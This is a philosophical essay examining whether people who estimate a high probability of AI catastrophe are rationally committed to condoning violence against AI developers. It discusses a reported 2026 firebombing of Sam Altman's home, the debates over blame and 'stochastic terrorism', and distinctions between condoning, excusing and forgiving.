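# Does a high probability of AI catastrophe commit a rational person to condoning violence?

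## The argument that high risk commits a person to condoning violence

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. The term started as half-joking shorthand among people who worry about AI and has since spread well beyond them. People with a high P(doom) are often called "doomers", and some now call themselves that.

Some critics argue that anyone who believes AI will probably destroy humanity must, to be consistent, condone violence against the people building it. This is the condoning argument. To condone an act is to treat it as acceptable although it is wrong or prohibited, and a person can condone an act without doing it, ordering it or calling for it. Critics make this argument far more often than people who put the risk that high, and leading figures among those people reject it.

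### How high the estimates are

In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), an episode of the interview show Doom Debates, Liron Shapira estimated a chance of around 50% that the world will be on an irreversible path to ruin by 2050. He often gives a range of 10% to 90% because he doesn't mean the figure to be precise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, later put the odds of human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10% to 20%, as the commentator Andrew Doyle recounts. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an example. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), gave no number but called it likely that all humans will die.

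These people's estimates are for different outcomes. Hinton's is for extinction. MacAskill's is for takeover, which some humans might survive. Shapira has in mind a world without human descendants, overrun by AIs whose values people would find monstrous or empty. Some famous claims are also conditional, such as the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone who is 95% sure of that claim but thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2050 has a P(doom) for 2050 of about 48%, assuming nothing else could cause doom.

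Critics seldom say how high the probability must be to commit a person to condoning violence. If the reasoning runs on expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), the threshold might be very low. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. So the argument, if it works, probably applies to Hinton as well as Shapira. It may even apply to people inside the AI companies. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On this reasoning, some developers would have to condone violence against themselves. That odd result doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that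 the conclusion depends on more than the probability.

### The attack of April 10, 2026

The argument had circulated for years before an attack on April 10, 2026 made it urgent. At about four that morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set an exterior gate on fire but injured nobody. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that authorities allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. According to the criminal complaint, he was carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity.

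State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. These charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). In June, police were investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

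Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19 at a July 8 hearing. His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The court also heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment in place of ordinary prosecution, but the defense was not seeking it at that point.

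The attack can't settle whether a high P(doom) commits a person to condoning violence, because that question is about what a consistent person ought to accept, and one man's conduct doesn't show that. If the lawyer is right about the psychosis, the attack is also poor evidence of where a high P(doom) leads someone who is reasoning well.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and early press coverage described a second attack on Altman's home. But in a statement that Zvi reproduces, an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman, and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

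Attention turned quickly to the groups that campaign against advanced AI. PauseAI said that the accused had no role in the organization, but that he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Lozano and Oyekanmi report that none contained an explicit call to violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI and a separate group, StopAI, both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. People still argued bitterly over who else was to blame. Some also made a separate complaint, which could hold even if nobody else was to blame, that people with a high P(doom) might have no consistent way to object to the attack.

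### Shapira's question to Alioto

That complaint came up at the end of the Doom Debates episode. Shapira had invited anyone to argue that people worried about AI extinction had called for violence. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer with 25 years in the industry, accepted days after the attack. They spent most of the hour debating whether a sentence about airstrikes in a 2023 *TIME* article called for violence.

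Shapira then raised a view he associated with Sarah Haider and many others on social media, and he links to Haider's April 2026 post on X. In his paraphrase, Haider says that if she had a high P(doom), she would call for violence or at least condone it, and that doomers should admit that their beliefs imply this. Shapira disagrees with her, but he thinks she argues in good faith and considers her one of the position's best representatives.

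The "or at least" in that paraphrase matters because many people could decline to call for violence simply to avoid going to prison or ruining their cause. That wouldn't excuse them from the second half of the claim. Someone who privately approves of the act but says nothing in public has condoned it in every sense Haider's argument requires.

Alioto first responded that this is "an absolutely valid argument." He said he objected to how Shapira got to 50%, but not to what 50% implies. He had responded similarly about treaty enforcement earlier, accepting the logic but rejecting the starting point. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. On this first answer, the doomer's mistake is the probability, and someone who really did face a 50% chance of doom would be right to condone violence.

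Shapira suspected a misunderstanding, because they had just spent an hour using "violence" to mean military enforcement of a treaty. He clarified that the people he had in mind thought doomers should condone things like the firebombing of Altman's house. Alioto immediately reversed his position and said, "I categorically reject it," because nobody is responsible for the acts of people who happen to share their beliefs.

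Alioto may not have contradicted himself. Perhaps his yes was about lawful force, which states use under public rules that people can know and obey, and his no was about private violence, by individuals or groups without legal authority. But then he gave the wrong reason, because he appealed to responsibility rather than legal authority.

Shapira replied that this didn't address the stronger claim, which was that condoning the attack would be rational for him even if he bore no responsibility for it. He added that he didn't think it would be rational. Alioto said "absolutely no" and explained that Shapira had been clear in public about not condoning the attack, and that other people's crimes don't count against Shapira's beliefs.

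This may all be true, but it doesn't answer Haider. Her complaint, as relayed, is that doomers fail to acknowledge an implication of their view, so observing that they don't acknowledge it is no rebuttal. By the end, the two men agree that condoning the attack would be irrational for someone with a 50% P(doom), but neither has explained why.

Alioto had come closer to giving a reason half an hour earlier, when he argued that violence permanently discredits the opinions of whoever commits it. He urged Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons by argument, and unlike the Weather Underground, the militant group that bombed the US Capitol. (Alioto described the two as sharing a cause, but the group bombed the Capitol in 1971 over the Vietnam War.) His argument is a claim about what violence achieves. If this claim is correct, it answers Haider directly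 without appealing to responsibility, because a person has no reason to approve of an act that sets back what they want.

### The argument in premises

Versions of this inference are easy to find, but people mostly post them as taunts. Zvi collected several from X after the attack. One poster said it is incoherent to believe someone is going to cause human extinction while insisting that nobody may stop that person by force. Another said that doomers' only logical reason to refrain from smaller acts of violence is that such acts don't work well enough, and that their views therefore ultimately justify violence of any kind. Others conclude from the absence of violence that doomers don't mean what they say. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, comes closer to a step-by-step argument. It starts with the risk being so great that stopping superintelligence should be the top priority,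 then moves to the need to prevent it, and then to making it illegal, the step at which it says doomers "wisely stop".

Set out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. Doom is probable.
2. Preventing doom outweighs almost any cost.
3. Violence against AI developers would make doom less probable.
4. A rational person condones whatever has the best expected outcome.
5. Whether a person is to blame for the violence makes no difference to whether it is rational for them to condone it.

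So a rational person with a high P(doom) condones violence against AI developers.

Only the first premise is about P(doom). Most people with high estimates would also accept the second, at least in a loose form, but the third and fourth come from the critic. A rational commitment is something a person must believe, intend or accept to be consistent with their other beliefs and aims, so someone who has never believed premise 3 or premise 4 isn't committed to what follows from them. To show that doomers are inconsistent, a critic has to show either that they already hold these premises or that any sensible person should.

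The third premise is also too weak as stated. P(doom) measures how probable the outcome already is, but the argument depends on how much an act would change that probability. Someone can put the risk at 50% and still think that an attack on an executive would leave it unchanged or raise it. Even a small reduction wouldn't be enough, because premise 4 concerns the *best* expected outcome. Violence would have to beat every available alternative, including lobbying, treaties, persuasion and technical safety work, after counting the harm it does. Suppose an attack cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point but also derailed a campaign for regulation that would have cut it by a full point. Premise 3 would be true of the attack taken by itself, but the risk would end up higher than if the attack had never happened.

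Premise 4 assumes more than its wording suggests. In the charge of inconsistency, "rational" means consistent with one's own beliefs and aims. Premise 4 adds the view that acts deserve acceptance if, and only if, they have the best expected results. Many people want good results but also don't want to be party to killing anyone, even by approving of it. They may be wrong about ethics, but the two aims don't contradict each other.

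Shapira conceded premise 5 for the sake of argument when he pressed Alioto. The premise distinguishes whether a person is blameworthy (an appropriate target of blame for an act or attitude) from what their beliefs commit them to. This distinction seems right, if limited. Someone can be wholly innocent of a crime and still hold beliefs that, if followed through, would require them to approve of it.

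### Which premise each reply denies

Alioto's first answer denies only premise 1. His second is that nobody is responsible for other people's acts. That could only work against premise 5, and it fails there too, because it shows that a person is not to blame for those acts without showing that blame determines what it is rational to condone.

Few people attack premise 2 directly. Soares, whom Zvi quotes, doesn't seem to dispute it: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

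People with high estimates most often reply by denying premise 3. In *Only law can prevent extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky holds that terrorism is worse than nonviolence at achieving political goals. *You can't trust violence*, written after the attack by another advocate of reducing AI risk, predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. The writer also fears it would turn AI into a security matter, with less public oversight and less room for international cooperation.

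Two further replies deny premise 4. Defenders of firm rules say that a person should keep to a rule against violence instead of trusting their own calculation in each case. Defenders of moral constraints say that some prohibitions on harming people hold even when breaking them would have better results. Zvi takes this second view when he says that violence against Altman would be immoral even if it were effective.

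According to the reply from state enforcement, "violence" in premise 3 and in the conclusion cannot cover both private attacks and lawful force. Shapira accepts force as a last resort against an egregious violation of an established government policy, and says this is standard for any governance proposal.

The poster who said that doomers refrain only because small-scale violence is ineffective has a fair point against someone who denies premise 3 but accepts premise 4. That person's refusal depends on an empirical claim and would end if the evidence went the other way. Zvi finds it maddening when critics assume that everyone who mentions ineffectiveness is in this position. He says people dwell on ineffectiveness because it isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that the violence is immoral. That seems a reasonable defense of what most doomers believe. It also means that each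 objection has to hold up on its own, since the moral one is needed if the practical one fails.

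## Blame and rationality: what being blameless leaves open

Premise 5 separates blame for violence from the rationality of condoning it. Testing it requires distinguishing four questions that people treated as one in the weeks after the attack on Altman's home.

Suppose an engineer publishes a report concluding that a dam will probably fail and drown the town below it. A stranger reads the report and beats up the dam's manager.

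The report probably helped cause the beating, if the stranger would otherwise have stayed at home. But it's easy to be a cause in this sense, since the manager also helped cause it by turning up for work that day.

The engineer probably isn't complicit in the beating, since he took no part in it and had no idea it was coming. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases it on intentionally taking part in what others do, even if one person's share makes no difference. One of his cases is the firebombing of Dresden, a raid so large that no single airman changed the result. John Gardner argued in a 2007 article that an accomplice must make a causal difference through the person who commits the wrong. On most accounts, it also matters whether the accomplice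 knew, or should have known, what they were helping someone to do.

If he exaggerated the danger to get attention, people could still rightly blame him for that, even if the stranger had never read the report.

Whether the engineer's beliefs support the beating depends on what he thinks and wants, not on whether he is to blame for it. He thinks the dam will probably fail, and he wants the town to survive. That doesn't commit him to approving of the beating unless he also thinks it would make the town safer, and perhaps not even then.

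Blame and rational support can come in any combination, as the examples in this table show. "Supported" means the person's own beliefs and aims favor the act.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthy | A car dealer hides faulty brakes because he wants the sale and thinks nobody will find out. | A man who wants above all to keep his license drives home drunk, past a police checkpoint he knows about. |
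| Not blameworthy | A host serves a cake with a "nut-free" label. The bakery got the label wrong, and a guest with an allergy falls ill. | A woman with a phobia of flying drives a thousand miles, although she thinks driving is more dangerous and only wants to arrive safely. |

The condoning argument doesn't fit neatly into one cell, because the blame is for an attack that somebody else carried out and the rational support is for the doomer's own attitude to that attack. Alioto's answer to Shapira was about blame for the attack, but Haider's complaint is about the attitude, so that answer doesn't refute premise 5.

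### Clare's child and Jackson's three drugs

Two well-known cases in moral philosophy show why a blameless person can still be wrong, and why a person can be right to choose an option they know isn't best.

The first is from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to a stranger in need. She loves her child, so she benefits the child. Clare is a consequentialist, so she thinks people ought to do whatever has the best results, and by that standard she has acted wrongly. But by the same standard she ought to keep her love for her child, because the world goes better if parents love their children this way. So Parfit thinks Clare can say that she did wrong but isn't to blame, because she acted on a motive it would have been wrong to get rid of. He calls this blameless wrongdoing.

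Parfit argues that Clare is blameless even though she knowingly acts wrongly and could have done otherwise. She would have done otherwise only if her motives had been different, and she was right not to change them. Readers who find this too forgiving can rely on the example of the host and the cake, which separates blame from harm without any theory of motives, but Clare's case is closer to the condoning argument. A doomer might recoil from violence so firmly that they would refuse to condone it even in a rare case where it would have the best results. If consequentialism is true, refusing in that case would be a mistake, but it may be a blameless one, because a person who recoils from violence probably does much more good than harm over a lifetime.

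The other case is from a 1991 article by Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs to choose from for a patient with a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which.

If, for illustration, a complete cure has a value of 10, partial relief 7 and death −1,000, then the first drug is worth 7. Each of the others has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000), or −495. Jill should prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would do better. A sensible doctor chooses what is best on her evidence, which in this case differs from what is best in fact.

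If Jill picks one of the riskier drugs and happens to cure the patient, she has still behaved terribly. Similarly, if historians one day found that some act of violence had delayed a catastrophe, that wouldn't show that anyone should have condoned it beforehand.

Jackson's case also helps with Alioto's other complaint, that the 50% estimate is false and that "from false comes anything." A false belief can still be reasonable. The host was wrong about the cake, but it was reasonable to serve it. To show that acting on a high P(doom) is unreasonable, Alioto would have to show that the evidence doesn't support the estimate, and humanity's eventual survival wouldn't prove that.

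Even this wouldn't answer Haider, because she accuses doomers of inconsistency. Suppose a doctor is convinced, for no good reason, that the second drug is the cure. Her belief is badly founded, but she would still be inconsistent if she held it, wanted the patient cured and saw no reason to prescribe the drug. Doomers could likewise be wrong about the risk and still be inconsistent about what follows from it.

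### Who blamed whom after the attack

The people who blamed doomers in April 2026 made claims of quite different strengths.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the most cautious of these claims. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." He is claiming that the ideas have effects, and he suggests that some speakers have been careless. Both could be true even if no doomer is complicit in anything.

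Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, went further in a post quoted by the journalist Robert Wright (2026) in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*: "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies.'" "Outcome" implies that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares caused the attack, and "logical" implies that accepting the book's argument commits a person to condoning violence. These claims need different evidence, because a book can inspire an attack that its argument doesn't support, and a book whose argument does support violence might inspire none if nobody reads it or acts on it.

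The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes someone at the White House telling doomers to look seriously at "what they have helped incite." Inciting is a form of complicity, and it normally means urging people on. The American legal test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that states can't punish advocacy of lawbreaking unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that argues for an international treaty clearly doesn't meet that test.

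As Shapira remembers it, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article a call for violence. Shapira says that when news broke that the accused had joined PauseAI's Discord forum, Andreessen posted something like "Aha, checks out." Zvi treats a post by Andreessen as an example of something worse, either an implicit call for violence against opponents or a wish to jail them for their speech. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, often comes up in the same argument, but Zvi reports a narrower complaint from him, that people were using the word "traitor". Zvi deliberately avoids that word and asks others to do the same. A complaint about name-calling doesn't depend on whether the name-calling led to an attack.

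Wright reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against what she considers AI alarmism, read some of the accused's Discord posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process." But posts like these can't show whether the talk changed him or he went looking for it, so they don't establish that warnings about extinction helped cause the violence. Zvi raises the same problem about PauseAI's forum and says that nobody knows the answer.

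Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues more generally in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. The Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and some white supremacists commit attacks to hasten the collapse they expect. Both movements also tell their followers that violence is good, which weakens the comparisons. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Nearly all of them have never attacked anyone, so if apocalyptic belief does make violence more likely, the effect on any one believer must be tiny.

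Anyone who blames the attack on warnings of extinction must also consider that some of those warnings came from AI executives, including Altman. He once told an audience that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us" (Gizmodo, *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*). In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Platformer, *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*). If giving such a warning makes someone partly to blame for the attack, Altman is partly to blame for an attack on his own home. Abrams more or less accepts the premise and asks executives to tone down their language. Lehane could reply that saying AI might kill everyone is different from saying it will. That may be right, but he would then be objecting to particular estimates or ways of putting them, and would need to say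 which ones.

Wright thinks people who neither espouse an act nor mean to encourage it aren't morally responsible if someone commits it after reading their words. He still thinks it's fair to ask whether some speech makes terrible acts more likely, partly so that conscientious people can adjust what they say. He applies the same question to everyone, including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation. Wright sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as more of a cause than the impression that rich people are stopping those arguments from getting a fair hearing. He doesn't blame Brockman either. Wright acknowledges that this is speculation, but it's a fair warning against singling out one cause because it comes from an opponent.

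### "Stochastic terrorism"

Critics of doomers often drew on an existing theory, that of "stochastic terrorism." According to Popula's *Four Notes on Stochastic Terrorism* (2019), the term appeared around 2010 and meant using mass communication to stir up lone attackers whose violence is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable." On this theory, the real terrorist is the person who stirs up the attackers. Later users loosened the term until it could cover almost any public demonization of a person or group.

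The statistical part of the theory makes sense. Suppose a message reaches ten million people and doubles each person's chance of committing an attack, from one in a hundred million to two in a hundred million. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If an attack then happens, there is about a 50% chance that it would have happened without the message, and nobody can tell by looking at the attack. So the message can make the world more dangerous even though nobody can attribute a particular attack to it.

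The pseudonymous commentator Tenobrus, whom Zvi and Yudkowsky quote with approval, calls the term unfalsifiable. That's roughly right about single attacks but wrong about the general claim, because researchers could in principle compare rates of violence with and without a certain kind of rhetoric.

People also apply the theory of stochastic terrorism selectively. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, conservatives such as JD Vance blamed liberal rhetoric, an argument liberals had long used against them. The gunman probably wasn't acting on progressive outrage, according to Jacobin's *On Stochastic Terrorism and Speech as Violence* (2024), whose author has never seen anyone apply the theory consistently. The AI dispute has the same problem. Zvi notes that some supporters of faster AI development have called people who delay it murderers, on the grounds that AI could cure diseases,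 and have threatened or called for violence against them. Anyone who thinks saying "everyone dies" is stochastic terrorism should think the same of calling those people murderers.

In "Against Stochastic Terrorism," an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the concept of stochastic terrorism. He puts the fault for a violent act 100% on the perpetrator and "0%" on people who previously criticized the victim. He admits that assigning blame this way only works alongside a separate norm against violence outside the state, and that this norm is "less than entirely secure."

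His readers made some good objections. One pointed out that the theory predicts a higher rate of attacks, so the survival of most people who are denounced proves little. Another compared a speaker to someone who sells poison. The buyer who uses it is a murderer, but it's still reasonable to ask whether the seller took precautions. A third said that defenders of free speech should admit that some speech will lead to killings and argue that restricting speech would be worse.

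The 0% is hard to defend as a general rule, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. If someone hires a killer, both the killer and the client are fully guilty. So a person can accept Alexander's 100% and still think that a reckless speaker deserves some blame. The 0% is much more plausible for ordinary criticism by people who want nobody hurt, which is mostly what he has in mind.

Yudkowsky takes a middle position in *Only law can prevent extinction*. He says a movement's leaders have some responsibility to ask their people to behave, but that no one can reasonably expect much more of them. They can't succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. He also thinks it would be foolish to stop criticizing something as dangerous as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model just because a disturbed person might overreact. The model had proved able to find critical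 security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

He also concedes that society has good reason to penalize factions that seem to benefit from violence, because otherwise a leader could send assassins and then disown them. His critics could use this concession, since it would justify a kind of penalty without blame, a bit like holding a company liable for an accident that nobody there could have prevented. But he thinks such penalties have gone too far when a movement's leaders beg for peace while some of its opponents goad its members to attack.

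The condoning argument is itself risky to broadcast, by the standard its proponents apply to doomers. If "AI will probably kill everyone" might push an unstable person toward violence, then "AI will probably kill everyone, and anyone who really believed that would use violence" seems more likely to. Yudkowsky makes much the same point, with some sarcasm, and adds that his opponents have a right to say what they believe. Haider asks whether the argument works, which is different from taunting people with it. But anyone who accuses doomers of reckless speech should be careful about how they present the condoning argument.

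### The words Zvi wants people to drop

Zvi defends almost all of the major voices on AI risk, but he doesn't think everyone on his side has spoken well. He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil," and to stop saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, that violence is the inevitable result of failing to stop them, or "what did you expect." He asks this even of people who think the statements are accurate, so he doesn't treat sincerity as a complete defense. He also criticizes PauseAI for responding to the attack by calling itself the peaceful path and saying that such situations are why the world needs a thriving pause movement. He thinks language like that risks inflaming things for little gain.

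He thinks people may still state a P(doom), or say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, provided they believe it. "Not moral blame. Cause and effect," he writes. Calling someone a mass murderer is different because it is a judgment about what that person deserves. The distinction seems useful, but it won't reassure everyone, because a prediction that a company's work will kill every child on Earth invites listeners to judge the people doing the work, even if the speaker doesn't.

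Zvi doesn't go as far as Alexander's 0%. He thinks a group isn't responsible for everyone who posts on its public forum or repeats its slogans. But he also says that people who find violent people echoing their rhetoric should examine it closely, which makes sense only if rhetoric might contribute to violence. He is most hostile to critics who argue that nobody may state a belief in doom because it might lead someone to support violence. He is willing to negotiate with those who conclude only that people have a duty to state it less bluntly.

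None of this affects premise 5. If every doomer adopted Zvi's rules, they would be less open to blame, but their beliefs would still have the same implications.

### Blame for one's own attitude

"Blame" could mean blame for the violence or blame for condoning it. Premise 5 concerns only the first, so it leaves open whether a person can condone violence blamelessly.

Suppose a shopkeeper is delighted to learn that a stranger has burned down a rival's store. He had nothing to do with the fire, but his friends can still think less of him for his delight. Robert Adams argued in "Involuntary Sins" (1985) that people can be to blame for states of mind such as hatred and contempt even if they never chose them. Angela Smith argued in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) that people are responsible for such attitudes because the attitudes reflect what they take to matter, so others can fairly ask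 for a justification.

So a doomer who condoned the attack on Altman's home couldn't defend that attitude just by saying it fitted their beliefs, because the car dealer's conduct fits his beliefs and aims too. If Haider is right about what a high P(doom) implies, doomers are committed to an attitude that other people could rightly blame them for, which is a much more serious accusation than an error in logic.

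How much we can blame a person for an attitude also depends on what we can know about it. In *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, elevin11 agrees with Alexander that the term is broken but argues that people who publicly endorse violence should lose social standing, with a way back if they apologize. Because nobody can see what others privately intend, elevin11 would judge only explicit statements and conduct, and so would not blame someone who says only that AI will probably kill everyone. But elevin11 also wants to require close associates of people who encourage violence to condemn it explicitly. Zvi complains that critics who make such demands keep raising the standard for how loudly a person must condemn something and for what reasons. Silence alone is poor grounds for blame, since a person might say nothing because they approve or because they hadn't heard the news.

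Blame for an attitude can also affect whether the attitude is rational. If someone doesn't want to approve of murder, the blame they would deserve for condoning an attack gives them a reason, based on their own aims, not to condone it. Premise 5 doesn't rule out this reason, because it makes only blame for the *attack* irrelevant. A critic who wants to exclude it has to rely on premise 4, under which only outcomes count.

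## What it means to condone an act

Premise 4 is the claim that a rational person condones whatever has the best expected outcome. To test this claim, we need to know what condoning is, because condoning is easy to confuse with other responses to a wrong.

Suppose Nadia has campaigned for years to stop a factory from dumping solvent into the river her town drinks from. Another campaigner once suggested breaking into the factory's office to look for proof, and she talked him out of it. Then a thief who has never heard of the campaign breaks in and steals some laptops to sell. Nadia is delighted when the police recover the laptops, find records of the dumping on one, and put a stop to it.

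She is pleased about something the burglary led to, but she hasn't condoned the burglary, because that would require treating the break-in itself as acceptable. She can be pleased with the result and still think the thief should go to court. The table shows what each response would require in her case.

| Response | What it involves | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Doing the act | She breaks in herself. |
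| Inciting | Urging someone to do it | She tells the other campaigner to go ahead. |
| Endorsing | Giving it positive support | She says the thief did the right thing. |
| Condoning | Treating it as acceptable although it is wrong or prohibited | She says a break-in is nothing to object to. |
| Tolerating | Putting up with it while disapproving | She thinks the thief did wrong but decides not to make a fuss. |
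| Excusing | Judging that it was wrong but that the person wasn't to blame | She learns that a gang had threatened the thief's children. |
| Forgiving | Giving up resentment while still judging the act wrong | She normally can't, because the thief didn't wrong her. |
| Understanding the motive | Seeing why the person did it | She learns that he was in debt. |
| Being glad of a result | Welcoming something it led to | She celebrates the end of the dumping. |

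### Accepting, tolerating and forgiving

Philosophers dispute some of these boundaries. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Forgiveness* quotes Charles Griswold, who uses "condone" both for accepting an act without disapproving of it and for tolerating an act while disapproving of it. The same entry gives Jean Hampton's narrower definition, in which condoning an act means accepting it "without moral protest (either inward or outward)" after giving up the judgment that it was wrong.

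The condoning argument needs the narrower sense. Haider complains that a high P(doom) supports violence, but a person who disapproves of an attack might still tolerate it out of laziness or fear, whatever their P(doom). The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* adds a third sense, from Luke Russell, in which condoning a wrong means failing to resist it strongly enough. This sense fits a head teacher who gives a bully a token punishment, but it's harder to apply to a blogger, who can only choose how strongly to object.

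Philosophers have worked harder to separate condoning from forgiving than from any other response. Most think that only a victim, or perhaps someone close to the victim, can forgive. So only a few people can forgive whoever attacked Altman's home, but anyone can condone the attack.

Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, argued in "Forgiveness" (1973–74) that forgiving and condoning are hard to keep apart. *Imperative Values of a Logical Forgiveness* (Naik 2010) quotes a passage in which Kolnai considers two cases. If the wrong is still going on, forgiving it means accepting it, which confirms it and makes it worse. If the wrongdoer has repented and made amends, there is nothing left to forgive. Forgiveness is therefore "either unjustified or pointless."

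Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001) that a person can give up resentment and still hold that the act was seriously wrong, that we can expect better of the person who did it, and that the victim deserved better. Someone who drops one of these judgments is doing something other than forgiving, such as excusing or condoning. For example, someone who says "these things happen all the time" gives up the judgment that the wrong was serious. Someone who says "what did you expect," one of the phrases Zvi wants people to stop using about attacks on AI labs, also drops one of these judgments. A speaker can therefore condone an attack without meaning to.

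Understanding a motive is also different from condoning the act. Hieronymi discusses David Novitz, who thought forgiveness came from seeing the wrong through the offender's eyes. Novitz admitted that a closer look may instead show how selfish or cruel the offender was, and the victim may rightly get angrier. A doomer who says they can see how fear of extinction might drive someone to violence has only explained the violence. They would be condoning it if they added that the fear made it all right.

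"Condone" is also an odd word for the argument's conclusion. In the encyclopedia's example, a stranger who treads on your foot to warn you about a pickpocket has done nothing wrong, so there is nothing to forgive or condone. If having the best expected outcome made violence right, doomers would have to call it justified, and "condone" would fit only because the violence is illegal. Critics who say "condone" may therefore be making a stronger accusation than they realize.

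Kolnai thought condoning was bad by definition, which would settle too quickly whether condoning a wrong can ever be good. In *Virtuous condonation*, Geoffrey Scarre (2014) argues that it can express compassion, tolerance of human frailty or a love of friendly relations. That seems right for a friend's drunken insult but much less plausible for a firebombing.

### From one's own choices to other people's acts

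Premise 4 sounds like an ordinary rule of practical reasoning that philosophers call instrumental rationality. If Nadia intends to stop the dumping and believes that only a lawsuit will stop it, she is irrational unless she intends to sue or gives up her aim. But this rule applies to Nadia's own choices, and she didn't choose the burglary.

Getting from there to an attitude toward the thief's act takes two more steps. The first is that if someone wants an outcome, and thinks an event would bring it about without too much harm, they should prefer that the event happen. This is plausible, but it applies to natural events as well as crimes. Nadia should also prefer that a drought happen if it would expose the factory's waste pipe, but that doesn't mean she condones the drought.

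The second step is the moral view in premise 4 that only expected results decide whether an act is acceptable. People can consistently reject this view. Suppose a murdered man's organs save five patients. The patients can be glad to be alive and still say the murder was unacceptable, even if the killer did it to save them.

The critic might argue more directly that a doomer who thinks it would be right for them to attack an AI developer must, to be consistent, think the same of anyone else in the same position. R. M. Hare made this consistency requirement central to his moral philosophy, and it's hard to deny. But it only helps a critic who has already shown that the doomer must think such an attack would be right.

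The critic is still right that a doomer who believed an attack had made everyone's survival more likely would have to welcome that effect, and might be ashamed to say so. This isn't condoning, for the same reason that Nadia's delight isn't. But it may explain why the accusation stings, since other people can find it hard to tell whether someone only welcomes an effect or also approves of what caused it.

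### The butler and the demon

Even someone who thinks that only outcomes matter has to distinguish the effects of violence from the effects of condoning it. Confusing the two leads to what philosophers call the wrong kind of reason problem.

*The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi 2005) gives the example of a butler suspected of a crime. His desire for revenge is a reason to believe he did it. If a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar, then believing he is guilty would save your life. That also counts in favor of the belief, but it has no bearing on whether he is guilty.

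Hieronymi explains the difference by separating the question of whether the butler did it from the question of whether it would be good to believe that he did. Someone who answers yes to the first thereby believes he is guilty, while someone who answers yes only to the second believes it would be good to think him guilty, and may still be sure he is innocent. The right kind of reason for an attitude bears on the question that a person settles in forming it. Such a reason can still be a poor one. A motive of revenge bears on whether the butler did it, but he may have wanted revenge and done nothing about it.

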